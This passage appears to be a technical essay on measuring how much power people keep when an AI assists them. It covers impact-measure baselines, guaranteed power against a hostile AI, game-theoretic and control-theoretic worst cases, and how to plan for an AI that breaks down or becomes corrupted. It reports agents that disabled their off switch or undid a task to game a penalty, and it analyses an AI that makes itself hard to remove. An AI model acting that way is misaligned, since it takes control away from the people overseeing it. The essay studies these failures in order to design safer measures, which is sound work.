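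In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues define doing nothing as an action with the same effect as turning the AI off for one step. They compare two baselines that use this action. In the *inaction* baseline, the AI has done nothing since the start. In the *stepwise inaction* baseline, the AI has acted as it really did until its latest action, which is replaced with doing nothing. For a driver, the first baseline is like never having left the garage, and the second is like falling asleep at the wheel.

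Each baseline has its own odd results. Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on a conveyor belt carrying a vase, with a reward for an agent that took the vase off before it fell and broke. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. With several versions of the penalty, the agent therefore saved the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to bring the world closer to that baseline. None of the versions with the stepwise baseline led to this behaviour. But the stepwise baseline compares an action with doing nothing at that moment, and doing nothing while driving along a winding road means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest using a more sensible default, such as following the road, but admit that such defaults are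 hard to define for tasks in general.

Attainable utility preservation also uses a stepwise baseline. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli calculate the penalty for an action *a* as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

where *Qᵢ* is how well the AI could do on another objective *i* after taking that action, and ∅ is doing nothing. In this simple form, the AI does nothing for only one step and can then act as it likes, so it is paused rather than removed.

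Turner and colleagues show how much this matters using the example of a robot that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the other objective gives one point for every step the robot stays on, and γ is 0.996, as in their experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. If the robot does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although it would be 250 if the comparison were with a robot that really shut down. A robot they trained with this simple version did disable the switch. They propose having the imagined robot do nothing for several steps in a row, so that the comparison includes the shutdown.

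Looking further ahead doesn't solve every problem with the stepwise baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a self-driving car that accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The car incurs a penalty for the predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. By the time it reaches the light, doing nothing means running the pedestrian over, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to brake. The inaction baseline gives it one, because it compares the outcome with a world in which the car never set off. Krakovna therefore prefers the inaction baseline, combined with a reward for keeping the task done so that an agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

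The woman who has forgotten the way to two rooms is in a similar position to the pedestrian. If the baseline is an AI that stops today, it already includes her forgetting, so the AI has no reason to teach her the way again. If the baseline is an AI that never started, she still knows the way, and her forgetting counts as a loss. The second baseline is better for tracking dependence, even though it takes more guesswork.

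Neither baseline is a standard for how much power people should have. Vika explains in a reply to a reader that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. In newer work, someone still has to choose that default. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the AI runs, but it describes the measure as a comparison with a "distinguished baseline action".

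### An AI that does not go away

Stand-alone power is the power people would have with the AI removed, but they may be unable to remove it. If the AI can stop anyone from switching it off, the woman can't bring about the situation in which she would have 2 bits of power.

A badly designed comparison with inaction can encourage an AI to make itself harder to remove. Turner and colleagues consider a factory robot that predicts it will be shut down if it does nothing. If it hides instead, it keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty only for decreases in its abilities does not discourage hiding. In a small simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the inaction baseline disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only decreases in relative reachability or attainable utility, but left it alone when the penalty counted changes in either direction. However, penalising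 all changes can also discourage improvements that people want.

The calculation also assumes an AI that stops helping does nothing else. Rooms 3 and 4 count towards the woman's 2 bits because an absent AI can't bar them. If the AI refuses to open its four doors but stays in the building, it can still bar those two rooms when it sees her coming.

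## Computing human power against the least cooperative AI

An AI that stays in the building can hinder the woman as well as stop helping her. Her *guaranteed power* is what she can achieve whichever behaviour the AI adopts from a stated set. A goal counts only if she has a plan that achieves it against every behaviour in the set.

Of the eight rooms, only rooms 1 and 2 are open to her whatever the AI does, so her guaranteed power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With the helpful AI, her conditional power is 3 bits, so the other 2 bits are *power at the AI's discretion*. The AI could remove one of those bits by doing nothing, but it would have to bar rooms 3 and 4 to remove the other.

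When success depends partly on chance, we need the best chance she can secure for each goal:

$$G_g(s) = \max_{\pi_h}\;\min_{\pi_r \in \Pi}\;\Pr(\text{she reaches } g \mid s,\, \pi_h,\, \pi_r), \qquad I^{G}(s) = \log_2 \sum_g G_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here Π is the stated set of AI policies. The minimum corresponds to the policy that does the most damage to a given plan, and the maximum corresponds to the plan that does best against its most damaging policy. The formula still relies on a forecast of what other people will do.

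If Π includes both doing nothing and the AI's expected policy, a plan's worst result over Π can't be better than its result against either of those two. Guaranteed power therefore can't exceed stand-alone power or conditional power. In the eight rooms, guaranteed power is 1 bit, stand-alone power is 2 bits and conditional power is 3 bits.

This only works if all three calculations assume the woman's best plan or all three assume her predicted behaviour. Heitzig and Potham's formulas are based on her predicted behaviour, including her mistakes, while the maximum above assumes her best plan. If she has a key to room 1 but habitually asks the AI, which opens the door nine times in ten, her conditional capability for room 1 is 0.9, even though she could guarantee getting in by using her key.

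The ordering can also fail if Π does not include doing nothing. If something forced the AI to open every door on request and never bar one, her guaranteed power would be 3 bits, though she would have only 2 if the AI vanished.

### Who chooses first

Suppose two doors lead to the garden, and every night the AI bars exactly one of them. If the woman can see the bar before she sets off, she takes the other door and always gets out. If she has to choose a door before the AI places the bar, the AI can bar that door and stop her every time.

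Game theorists describe such differences with *effectivity functions*, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg applied to voting in committees in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*. An effectivity function records, for each group of people and each set of outcomes, whether the group can force the final outcome into that set. "Force" can mean two things:

- A group is *alpha-effective* if it has one plan that works against every reply (∃ plan, ∀ replies).
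- A group is *beta-effective* if, for every action by the others, it has some answer that works (∀ actions, ∃ answer).

The woman is beta-effective for reaching the garden, because one door stays open wherever the AI puts the bar. She isn't alpha-effective, because if she has to choose first, neither door works against both positions of the bar. Guaranteed power uses the alpha definition.

*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) describes two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Neither can make sure that the shirts match if they dress at the same time, but someone who dresses after seeing what the other is wearing can. Peleg models this by letting the later person choose a rule, such as "wear the colour the other person is wearing", while the earlier person just chooses a colour. Similarly, in the garden example, if the woman can see the bar, "take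 the open door" is a single plan that works every time, so she is alpha-effective after all. We can therefore use the alpha definition throughout, provided the game form specifies who moves when and what they can see.

In some game forms the order makes no difference. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) calls a two-player game form *determined* if, for every set of outcomes, either one player can force the outcome into the set or the other can keep it out. For these game forms, the alpha and beta definitions agree. The eight rooms are determined, since the AI can bar rooms 3 and 4 at the same time and gains nothing by waiting to see where she goes. The garden is not determined if she and the AI choose at the same moment, because she can't be sure of getting out and the AI can't be sure of keeping her in.

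In that case she can toss a coin, which gives her an even chance wherever the AI puts the bar. If she tries again every night, her chance of reaching the garden is over 99.9% after ten nights and approaches certainty. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) calls a strategy *almost-sure winning* if it succeeds with probability 1 whatever the opponent does. With a discount factor of 0.99 per night, her capability would be about 0.98. But this only works if the AI can't see the coin, and it doesn't help much if she needs to be in the garden tonight.

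The order can also affect how much power she can be sure of having in total. Suppose the AI in the eight rooms had only one bar and had to place it overnight. In the morning, she could see the bar and would have three rooms: 1, 2 and either 3 or 4. That is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The evening before, she could guarantee only rooms 1 and 2, or 1 bit. She would know that she would have a third room but not which one, so she couldn't make plans that depended on it being room 3 or room 4.

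### Guarantees over many steps

Most plans take more than one step, and logicians have developed languages for stating what a group can guarantee along the way. In coalition logic, which Marc Pauly developed, the formula [C]φ means that group C can make φ true at the next step. *Beyond Ability* (2026) spells out the underlying condition:

$$X \in E(C) \iff \exists\, s_C\; \forall\, s_{\bar C}:\; o(s_C, s_{\bar C}) \in X$$

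Group C can force the outcome into the set *X* if its members have a joint strategy *s_C* that leads there whatever strategy everyone else uses. This is alpha-effectivity again. In the eight rooms, the woman alone can make sure she is in room 1. She cannot do this for room 5 alone, but she and the AI can do it together. The logic treats everyone outside the group as a possible opponent. If a locksmith could open room 5, the woman and the locksmith could together guarantee that she is in it, but she still could not guarantee it alone. The formula for guaranteed power is less strict because it relies on a forecast that the locksmith will come.

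Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic, which extends this to "eventually" and "always". It can express that the woman has a strategy that will eventually take her to room 3, or one that will always keep her out of it. *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) describes coalition logic as essentially the one-step part of alternating-time temporal logic.

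To check whether she can guarantee a goal, we work backwards from the set of states in which she has attained it. We add every state in which she has an action that leads into the set whatever the AI does, and repeat this until there is nothing left to add. Suppose room 1 has an inner door to room 3 that the AI can't bar. We start with room 3, add room 1 because she can use the inner door, and then add the hallway because she can always enter room 1. So from the hallway she can guarantee room 3 by going through room 1, which we would miss if we looked only one step ahead. The inner door therefore raises her guaranteed power from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits.

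In *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games*, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008) study games in which both players choose at the same time in every round, so a player may have to choose moves at random. They calculate the highest probability of success that a player can enforce. Earlier methods approached this value from one side only, which made it hard to know when to stop. Their method, combined with an earlier one, gives lower and upper bounds that both converge on the true value. The lower bound is the safer one to report for guaranteed power, because stopping early can then only understate what the player can guarantee.

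### Guarantees in physical systems

An AI that controls machinery can open or bar a door, but it can also vary how hard it pushes at any moment, in any direction the machine allows. Engineers calculate guarantees for such systems with *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability*, which models control as a game between a controller and a *disturbance*, such as wind, another vehicle or a hostile machine. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) defines the set of states from which the controller can bring the system to a target by a deadline, and keep it out of an unsafe region until then, whatever the disturbance does.

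Suppose a woman can walk at up to 2 metres per second along a moving walkway, which an AI can run at up to 1 metre per second in either direction. There is a door every 5 metres ahead of her, and she has 10 seconds.

| What the AI does | Her top speed | Doors she can reach | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the walkway her way | 3 m/s | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Nothing | 2 m/s | 4 | 2 bits |
| Runs the walkway against her | 1 m/s | 2 | 1 bit |

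In realistic problems the worst disturbance is harder to find. The method looks for a function *V* of the state and the time that is zero or negative exactly where the controller can guarantee the target. If she has to be at the door when time runs out, *V* satisfies

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_u \max_d \; \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, d) = 0$$

where *f* is how fast the state changes, *u* is the controller's choice and *d* is the disturbance's. On the walkway, *f* is just *u* + *d*. Her best choice contributes −2|∂V/∂x| and the AI's worst contributes +|∂V/∂x|, which leaves −|∂V/∂x|. That is the equation for someone walking alone at 1 metre per second, in agreement with the last row of the table.

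The calculation lets the disturbance choose after the controller at every moment. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this information advantage makes the result conservative. The advantage makes no difference on the walkway, where the two speeds add up, but it would decide the outcome at the garden doors.

For more complicated systems, *MAGICS* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller against a disturbance trained to make it fail. This approach can overestimate what the controller can guarantee if training has not found the most damaging disturbance.

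### Ranking freedom of choice

Economists have asked a similar question about people living together. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, describes someone who walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. The law removes none of his options, but he may stop going for fear of being shot. Bervoets concludes that a list of a person's own options is not enough to judge their freedom, and compares game forms instead.

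He studies two rankings of game forms. *Max* compares the best outcome that could happen to a person, and *MaxMin* compares the best outcome the person can guarantee. Suppose a non-smoker is glad when other people can smoke a little but hates a room full of smoke. Max ranks a restaurant with a smoking area above one where nobody may smoke, because the other guests might smoke only a little. MaxMin ranks the restaurant with the smoking area lower, because they might smoke a lot.

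MaxMin is close to guaranteed power, but it uses the person's preferences and accounts for only one outcome. If the woman in the hallway prefers room 1 to room 2, losing room 2 doesn't change her MaxMin ranking, but it reduces her guaranteed power from 1 bit to zero.

Bervoets proves that four axioms together single out MaxMin. One of them requires that giving other people more options never increases a person's freedom. He considers this axiom too sweeping, since patients benefit when doctors gain the right to practise modern medicine. Guaranteed power has the same property, because adding behaviours to Π can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the AI learned to open a ninth room on request, the woman's conditional power would rise and her guaranteed power would stay at 1 bit. I don't count this against guaranteed power as a measure of what she could keep, but it makes guaranteed power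 a poor measure of how useful the AI is.

Other economists have proposed different measures for game forms. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, uses the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes, given information about how they interact. Like conditional power, this measure requires a forecast of what the others will do. *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* considers both the outcomes a person can bring about and those a person can rule out. The woman can't guarantee that she will get into room 3, but she can guarantee that she stays out of it. If room 3 were on fire, she would care about being able to stay out, and counting only the rooms she can reach would omit that.

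### Planning for the worst and scoring the expected

In the 2025 experiment with the key-fetching robot, the simulated human planned for the worst, but Heitzig and Potham scored the human's power with the robot's actual policy. The planning half of their model assigns each human action *a_h* a cautious value:

$$Q^m(s, g, a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-h}} \min_{a_r \in A_r(s)} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\,U(s', g) + \gamma\, V^m(s', g)\,\right]$$

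*U* is 1 when the person attains goal *g* and 0 otherwise, and *V^m* is the cautious value of the next state. *A_r(s)* is the set of actions the robot has not ruled out, and the *min* operator selects the one that would be worst for this person with this goal. People in the model tend to choose actions with high cautious values. The scoring half replaces the minimum with the robot's actual policy π_r.

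The eight rooms show what each half does. Suppose the AI plans to open every door on request and bar none, but has not ruled out doing otherwise. The woman is fully rational, has no habits and gets one try. If she wants to be in room 1, she goes there and succeeds. If she wants to be in room 5, every door has a cautious value of zero, because the AI might leave room 5 shut. In the model, she then picks a door at random, so she tries the right one only one time in eight. The same happens with rooms 3 and 4, which the AI might bar, and with rooms 6 to 8. With ζ = 2 and no discount, her power is log₂ (2 + 6 × 1/64), or about 1.07 bits. Her power is this low, even though the AI would have let her into any of the eight rooms, because she doesn't count on its cooperation when she chooses a door.

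The model also allows for habits. If her habit is to walk up to whichever door she wants, she reaches all eight rooms and has 3 bits. Her caution no longer matters, and 2 of those bits depend entirely on the AI's plan. If the AI planned to do its worst, she would have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's figure is therefore not guaranteed power, even though the formula for people's behaviour contains a worst case.

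Heitzig and Potham include the minimum to give the robot a reason to make binding commitments, since ruling out harmful actions makes people in the model bolder. They write that it is "not for realism". They use the actual policy for the score so that the score reflects the robot's best estimate of what people can attain.

One could also use the cautious value for the score. In the eight rooms this would give 1 bit, the same as guaranteed power. In general the score could be slightly lower than guaranteed power, because the minimum lets the robot see each action before responding, so tossing a coin to choose a garden door would achieve nothing. A robot trained on this score could raise it by handing over the keys or by making itself unable to bar doors. But the robot would get no credit for opening doors on request, as with any score that leaves out the AI's policy.

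Later work has moved away from the worst case. Heitzig and Potham (2026) drop the minimum and take people's behaviour as given, although in one of their results a rational person still considers possible every action that the robot has not ruled out. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig likewise hold the robot's policy fixed. They suggest monitoring how much power users retain by using logs of their interactions with the AI to compare how often they attain the goals they pursue with how often they would do so by chance. Such logs have the same gap as the log of the woman's movements around her building.

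### When the AI could do almost anything

Guaranteed power shrinks as the AI becomes more capable, and may fall to nothing against a very capable one. Suppose the AI could bar all eight doors. The woman couldn't guarantee reaching any room, so her guaranteed power would be log₂ 0, which is minus infinity, or zero bits if staying in the hallway counts as a goal. The man next door with the master key would get the same score if the AI could change his locks, and so would a prisoner. The measure therefore can't be used to choose between their situations, and an AI trained to raise it might find that no single improvement raised the score.

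This objection is serious if Π contains everything one can imagine an AI doing. The natural reply is to restrict Π, but the restriction should rest on facts that would still hold if the AI turned hostile. For example, the walkway's motor can't run faster than 1 metre per second, and an old-fashioned lock on room 1 has no motor for the AI to control. If we instead leave out every harmful behaviour because the AI is kind, only its expected policy remains, and guaranteed power becomes the same as conditional power.

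Engineers make this kind of assumption when they study machines that have lost control of some of their own parts. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022) considers *actuators*, such as motors or thrusters, that start producing uncommanded inputs. It examines whether the remaining actuators can still steer the system to its target when the faulty inputs can take any value within their physical range, including large ones that work against the controller. Bouvier and Ornik (2020), in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, study faulty inputs as large as the controller's own and apply their theory to a model of a fighter jet.

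In *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025), the controller can measure the faulty input and respond to it, so a target counts as *resiliently reachable* if, for every faulty input, some control reaches it. This is the beta order, as when the woman can see which garden door the AI has barred. It may overstate human power when the AI can hide what it is doing.

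Another reply is to measure how much the AI could slow people down, not only whether it could stop them. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2021) compares the shortest time a system needs to reach a target before and after it loses control of some actuators. If the woman controlled the walkway herself, she could reach a door 30 metres away in 10 seconds. If a hostile AI controlled it, she could still reach the door, but she would need 30 seconds.

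Discounting has a similar effect in the eight rooms. Suppose she could saw through the AI's bars. She would have about 1.74 bits of guaranteed power if sawing took 20 steps and about 1.03 bits if it took 200, counting only this delay. The measure can therefore still distinguish a weak bar from a strong one.

We can also ask how much interference a person could withstand. *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (2024) takes this approach to designing controllers. If the woman has 10 seconds to reach a door 15 metres away, she can guarantee getting there as long as the walkway runs against her at no more than half a metre per second. This limit is informative even though she can't guarantee reaching the door when the walkway runs against her at full speed.

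The physical limits of an AI are harder to establish than those of a motor. An AI with no arms might persuade a caretaker to lock room 1, so Π has to include what the AI could get other people to do. The AI might also have abilities that nobody has thought of. Leaving out something it can do may make guaranteed power look higher than it is, but never lower, so any figure for a very capable AI is best read as an upper limit.

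If the woman can guarantee nothing even with a careful list of the AI's abilities, I think the measure is correct, because she depends on the AI for everything. But it can't help her choose between two AIs with the same abilities if one bars a door once in a thousand days and the other does so every other day. To choose, she needs to know how likely each AI is to bar the door.

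## Allowing for a chance that the AI fails or turns

A measure of human power can distinguish a more reliable AI from a less reliable one if it includes the probability that the AI will fail. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest two possible additions that would do this, but they test neither. One makes the AI plan for the possibility that it becomes *defunct* and does nothing, and the other for the possibility that it becomes *corrupted* and tries to minimise human power.

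### An AI that might become defunct

The first method adds to the AI's model of the world a probability δ, at each step, that the AI stops working, either temporarily or for good. Heitzig and Potham put this event in a wrapper around the AI's learned model, so the AI can account for the risk without having broken down before.

Suppose the AI in the building with eight rooms can convert the locks on rooms 5 to 8 today, so that the woman can open them with an ordinary key. Using the key would take her one step longer than having the AI open them. There is a 10% chance that the AI breaks down for good overnight, and tomorrow she heads for a room.

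We work backwards from tomorrow. If the AI keeps the old locks, her capability for room 5 tomorrow will be 1 if the AI still works and 0 if it doesn't, so today it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the AI converts the locks, her capability will be 0.99 in both cases, counting only the extra step, so today it is 0.99. With ζ = 2, she has about 2.86 bits with the old locks and about 2.99 with the new ones. The 2.86 bits are the same as she would have if the AI opened its doors nine times in ten. An AI that ignored the risk would compare 3 bits with 2.99 and keep the old locks.

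In this example, the AI converts the locks only if it estimates its chance of breaking down at more than 1%, because the extra step loses 1%. Heitzig and Potham set a similar condition, δ > 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is the AI's own discount factor. If γ_r is 0.99, δ must be above 1% per step. They don't explain the condition, but a likely reason is that such an AI gives little weight to what happens after the first few hundred steps. If it expected to break down much later than that, the risk would hardly affect its plans.

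### An AI that might become corrupted

The second method adds a flag to each state of the world to show whether the AI is corrupted. At each step, the AI has a positive probability of becoming corrupted, and once corrupted it stays that way.

To see how this affects its plans, we need the quantity that Heitzig and Potham's AI tries to raise, *L*, which summarises human power now and in the future. For one person, and with two of their parameters set to 1, it satisfies

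$$2^{-L(s)} = 2^{-P(s)} + \gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,2^{-L(s')}\,\right]$$

where *P* is her present power in bits. This step-by-step form only works if a further parameter, ρ, which controls how strongly the AI avoids uncertainty, is also 1. The method therefore requires ρ = 1. Heitzig and Potham multiply *P* by −1 in every state where the AI is corrupted. They also multiply *L*(*s′*) by −1 when the AI is sound in state *s* but corrupted in state *s′*.

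Suppose the AI has not converted the locks, tomorrow is the last day, and there is a 10% chance that the AI is corrupted by then. A sound AI will give the woman 3 bits. A corrupted one could do the same, or it could bar rooms 3 and 4 and keep rooms 5 to 8 shut, which would leave her with 1 bit. After the change of sign, these outcomes count as −3 and −1, so the corrupted AI prefers the second. Today's AI is sound, so it counts that outcome as 1. The average of 2^(−power) for tomorrow is therefore 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.1625, equivalent to about 2.62 bits for certain.

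If the AI converts the locks today, a corrupted AI could bar only rooms 3 and 4 tomorrow. The woman would still have six rooms, and the average would be about 2.95 bits, ignoring the extra step. If the AI also got rid of its bars, she would have 3 bits whatever happened. An AI that planned only for a breakdown would have no reason to get rid of the bars, since a broken AI can't use them.

The change of sign goes wrong if corruption lasts longer than one day, because *L* is the logarithm of a sum. Suppose the corrupted AI leaves her with 1 bit on each of two days, and ignore discounting. For the corrupted AI, the sum is 2¹ + 2¹ = 4, so *L* is −2. Today's AI reverses the sign to get 2, which adds 2⁻² = 1/4 to its own sum. If she instead had a sound AI and 3 bits on each of the two days, that would add 1/8 + 1/8, which is also 1/4. The AI would consider the two futures equally good, and if they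 lasted three days it would prefer the corrupted one.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version avoids this problem by changing the sign of a plain sum instead of the sign of its logarithm. Two days with the corrupted AI then count as a loss of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, four times as much as two days with the sound one. The 2025 version is therefore safer when corruption lasts.

### Why an average hardly registers dependence

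We can also calculate the woman's power before she knows whether the AI will fail. Suppose a single random draw decides whether the AI helps her. If the chance of hostility is 10%, she can always reach rooms 1 and 2 and has a 0.9 chance of reaching any other room she chooses. Her power is then log₂ (2 + 6 × 0.81), or about 2.78 bits. We can calculate the other figures in this table the same way.

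| Chance that the AI fails | Power if failure means removal | Power if failure means hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 1% | 2.99 bits | 2.98 bits |
| 10% | 2.86 bits | 2.78 bits |
| 50% | 2.32 bits | 1.81 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Her guaranteed power is 1 bit in every row. A 10% chance that the AI takes six rooms from her lowers the average by only 0.22 bits, because her chance of reaching each of those rooms falls by a tenth.

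The average also ignores whether she would lose the rooms all at once. If the AI were reliable but six of the locks each jammed independently one time in ten, she would still have 2.78 bits. All six locks would jam together only one time in a million, whereas the AI has a one in ten chance of shutting her out of all six rooms. If the man next door's master key jammed one time in ten at every door, he would have log₂ (8 × 0.81), or about 2.70 bits, which is less than she has, even though nobody could shut him out.

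It also matters whether a failure lasts. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) trains agents to cope with an adversary that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) develops a faster learning algorithm for the same kind of problem. In these models, the adversary's chance of taking control does not depend on whether it did so at the previous step. If the woman faced a separate 10% risk of being shut out of room 5 each day, she would have a one in a thousand chance of being shut out on three particular days in a row. If there were instead a 10% chance that the AI had turned against her for good, that chance would be one in ten.

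Small risks do show up in the average over a long enough period. If the AI has a 1% chance each day of turning hostile for good, the chance that it will still be helping her after a year is only 2.6%. A forecast of her power at that point would be very close to 1 bit.

### Measures that give more weight to bad cases

One alternative is to list the AI policies that seem plausible and assume the AI will follow the worst one. Researchers do this with *robust Markov decision processes*, which model a series of choices when the probabilities of what follows each choice are uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how to build a set of plausible probabilities, for example from confidence intervals around past observations, and then look for the plan with the best worst-case result.

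Suppose engineers conclude that the AI opens each of its doors at least 80% of the time and bars rooms 3 and 4 at most 10% of the time each. In the worst case, the woman has log₂ (2 + 2 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.64), or about 2.63 bits of power. The calculation is the same as for guaranteed power, except that the worst case is drawn from what the AI seems likely to do rather than from everything it could do.

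The set can also specify whether the AI behaves consistently. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can choose at random once, see what happens and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, this plan is worth almost twice as much as the best plan that ignores past outcomes. Someone who knows that an AI always bars the same door can likewise learn to use the other one.

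Assuming that the AI is either loyal at every door or hostile at every door makes the calculation harder, because the worst case at one door then depends on the worst case at the others. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, working backwards one step at a time is possible only if the worst case in each state is independent of that in every other state. Without this independence, even evaluating a fixed plan can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

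We could instead limit how often the AI misbehaves. Grand-Clément describes a model called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", in which an adversary can depart from the expected behaviour at most *k* times. If the woman loses one step to each refusal or bar and can try again, she has about 2.98 bits when *k* is 1 and 2.79 when *k* is 10. We have to assume that she can tell when the AI has departed, which is easy if it leaves a door shut but harder if it gives her bad directions. We also need a reason why the AI would stop after *k* times, such as an owner who replaces it.

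Another possible limit is how far the AI can depart from what someone wants at each step. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary can alter each of an agent's actions, but only by a bounded amount. This limit suits steering errors better than locked doors, where a small change can determine whether the door opens.

If we do have probabilities, we can limit the chance of falling below a floor. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) gives a method for finding the plan with the highest floor, given a maximum probability of falling below it. A probability of 0 gives the worst case, and 0.5 gives the median. If the AI has a 10% chance of being hostile, the woman has a 90% chance of 3 bits and a 10% chance of 1 bit. Her floor is 1 bit if she accepts a 5% chance of falling short, and 3 bits if she accepts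 15%. The floor can therefore jump from 1 bit to 3 when the estimated risk drops from just above her limit to just below it. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes this kind of floor as a guarantee against uncertainty about the model. Here that means uncertainty about what kind of AI she has, not about chance events such as a lock jamming.

*Conditional value at risk* changes more gradually. It is the average result in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 20% of cases. For the woman, the AI is hostile in half of those cases and helpful in the other half, so the average is 2 bits. Grand-Clément shows that this is also the worst-case average over a set of probabilities. For the worst 20%, the set allows any outcome's probability to be up to five times the original estimate. A 10% risk of hostility can then become 50%, which again gives 2 bits. The measure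 therefore offers some protection against underestimating the risk, but not if the original estimate is zero.

The simplest alternative is to report conditional and guaranteed power side by side. The woman has 3 bits of conditional power and 1 bit of guaranteed power, while the man with the sticky master key has 2.70 bits of each. Nobody has to estimate how likely the AI is to turn hostile. But the two figures don't always show which situation is better, and someone with good evidence about that risk would want it reported as a third figure.

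### Who supplies the probability

The precaution can have no effect if the AI estimates its own reliability. In the example with the locks, the AI converts them if it thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking down but leaves them alone if it thinks the chance is 0.5%. Even an honest AI might underestimate that chance because it has no experience of failing.

Heitzig and Potham write of "forcing the system to assume" a small rate of failure, which suggests that the system's designers should choose the rate. Their wrapper keeps this assumption separate from what the AI learns, but it doesn't prevent wishful thinking elsewhere in the AI's model, for example about how well people would cope without the AI.

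The designers can't simply read the rate off the AI's record either. Suppose it has opened every door on request for 1,000 days. An AI with a 0.3% chance of failing each day would still have a perfect record that long about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would have a two in three chance of failing at least once in the next year. The calculation also assumes that the days are alike and independent, so it puts no useful limit on the chance of failure for an AI that is waiting for an opportunity.

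For training, designers could set the rate higher than they believe it is, so that the AI makes people less dependent on it. If they set it too high, the AI would spend too much time preparing for its own failure and too little helping people.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The measures are easiest to tell apart when we compare three things the AI could do. The middle column of figures assumes a 10% chance of hostility.

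| What the AI plans to do | Conditional power | Average with a chance of hostility | Guaranteed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rooms 5 to 8 shut | 2 bits | 1.86 bits | 1 bit |
| Open them on request | 3 bits | 2.78 bits | 1 bit |
| Convert the locks and remove its bars | 2.99 bits | 2.99 bits | 2.99 bits |

To predict what people will be able to do, we should average their power across the possible outcomes, using the best available estimate of the risk over the period that matters. Conditional power is close enough if the risk is very small. Someone who can't risk being shut out should also look at the separate outcomes, since the woman will have either 3 bits or 1, not the average of 2.78.

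For training an assistant, the average with a fixed, assumed risk has an advantage over the other two because it rewards the AI for opening doors on request, and rewards it more for giving the woman control of the doors.

Designers could also set a floor on human power. Heitzig and Potham consider letting an AI pursue some other objective as long as *L* does not fall below its starting value, though they warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. Because their *L* depends on the AI's expected policy, a floor on guaranteed power would protect people better if the AI later changed its policy.

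Certifying that people have kept control requires measuring guaranteed power across all the behaviours the AI is physically capable of. Average power could rise just because someone became more confident in the AI, even if the AI still held every key. Guaranteed power would rise only if something about the building changed, such as a lock, a bar or who has the keys, and an inspector can check those without knowing what the AI intends.

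## Commitments and off switches

In the eight rooms with a helpful AI, 1 of the woman's 3 bits is guaranteed and the other 2 are at the AI's discretion. A switch that stopped the AI before it could act against her would turn part of that permission into control, because she could switch it off and then walk to any of rooms 1 to 4. Her guaranteed power would rise from 1 bit to 2, which is her stand-alone power. A switch can't raise it further, because an AI that is off doesn't open rooms 5 to 8. To guarantee those rooms too, she would need the keys or an unbreakable promise from the AI to open the doors.

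### Two buttons

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper uses a small game to show why an AI that tries to increase human power would make promises. A robot can do task A or task B for a woman who wants one of them, but it doesn't know which. She has two buttons. The robot can label them, which commits it to doing A if she presses one and B if she presses the other. It can also leave them unlabelled and respond according to a secret plan, or ignore them and choose a task itself.

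| What the robot does | Her chance of getting A if she wants A, and B if she wants B | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons and must honour the labels | 1 and 1 | 1 bit |
| Does A whatever she presses | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
| Responds to unlabelled buttons | ½ and ½ | −1 bit |

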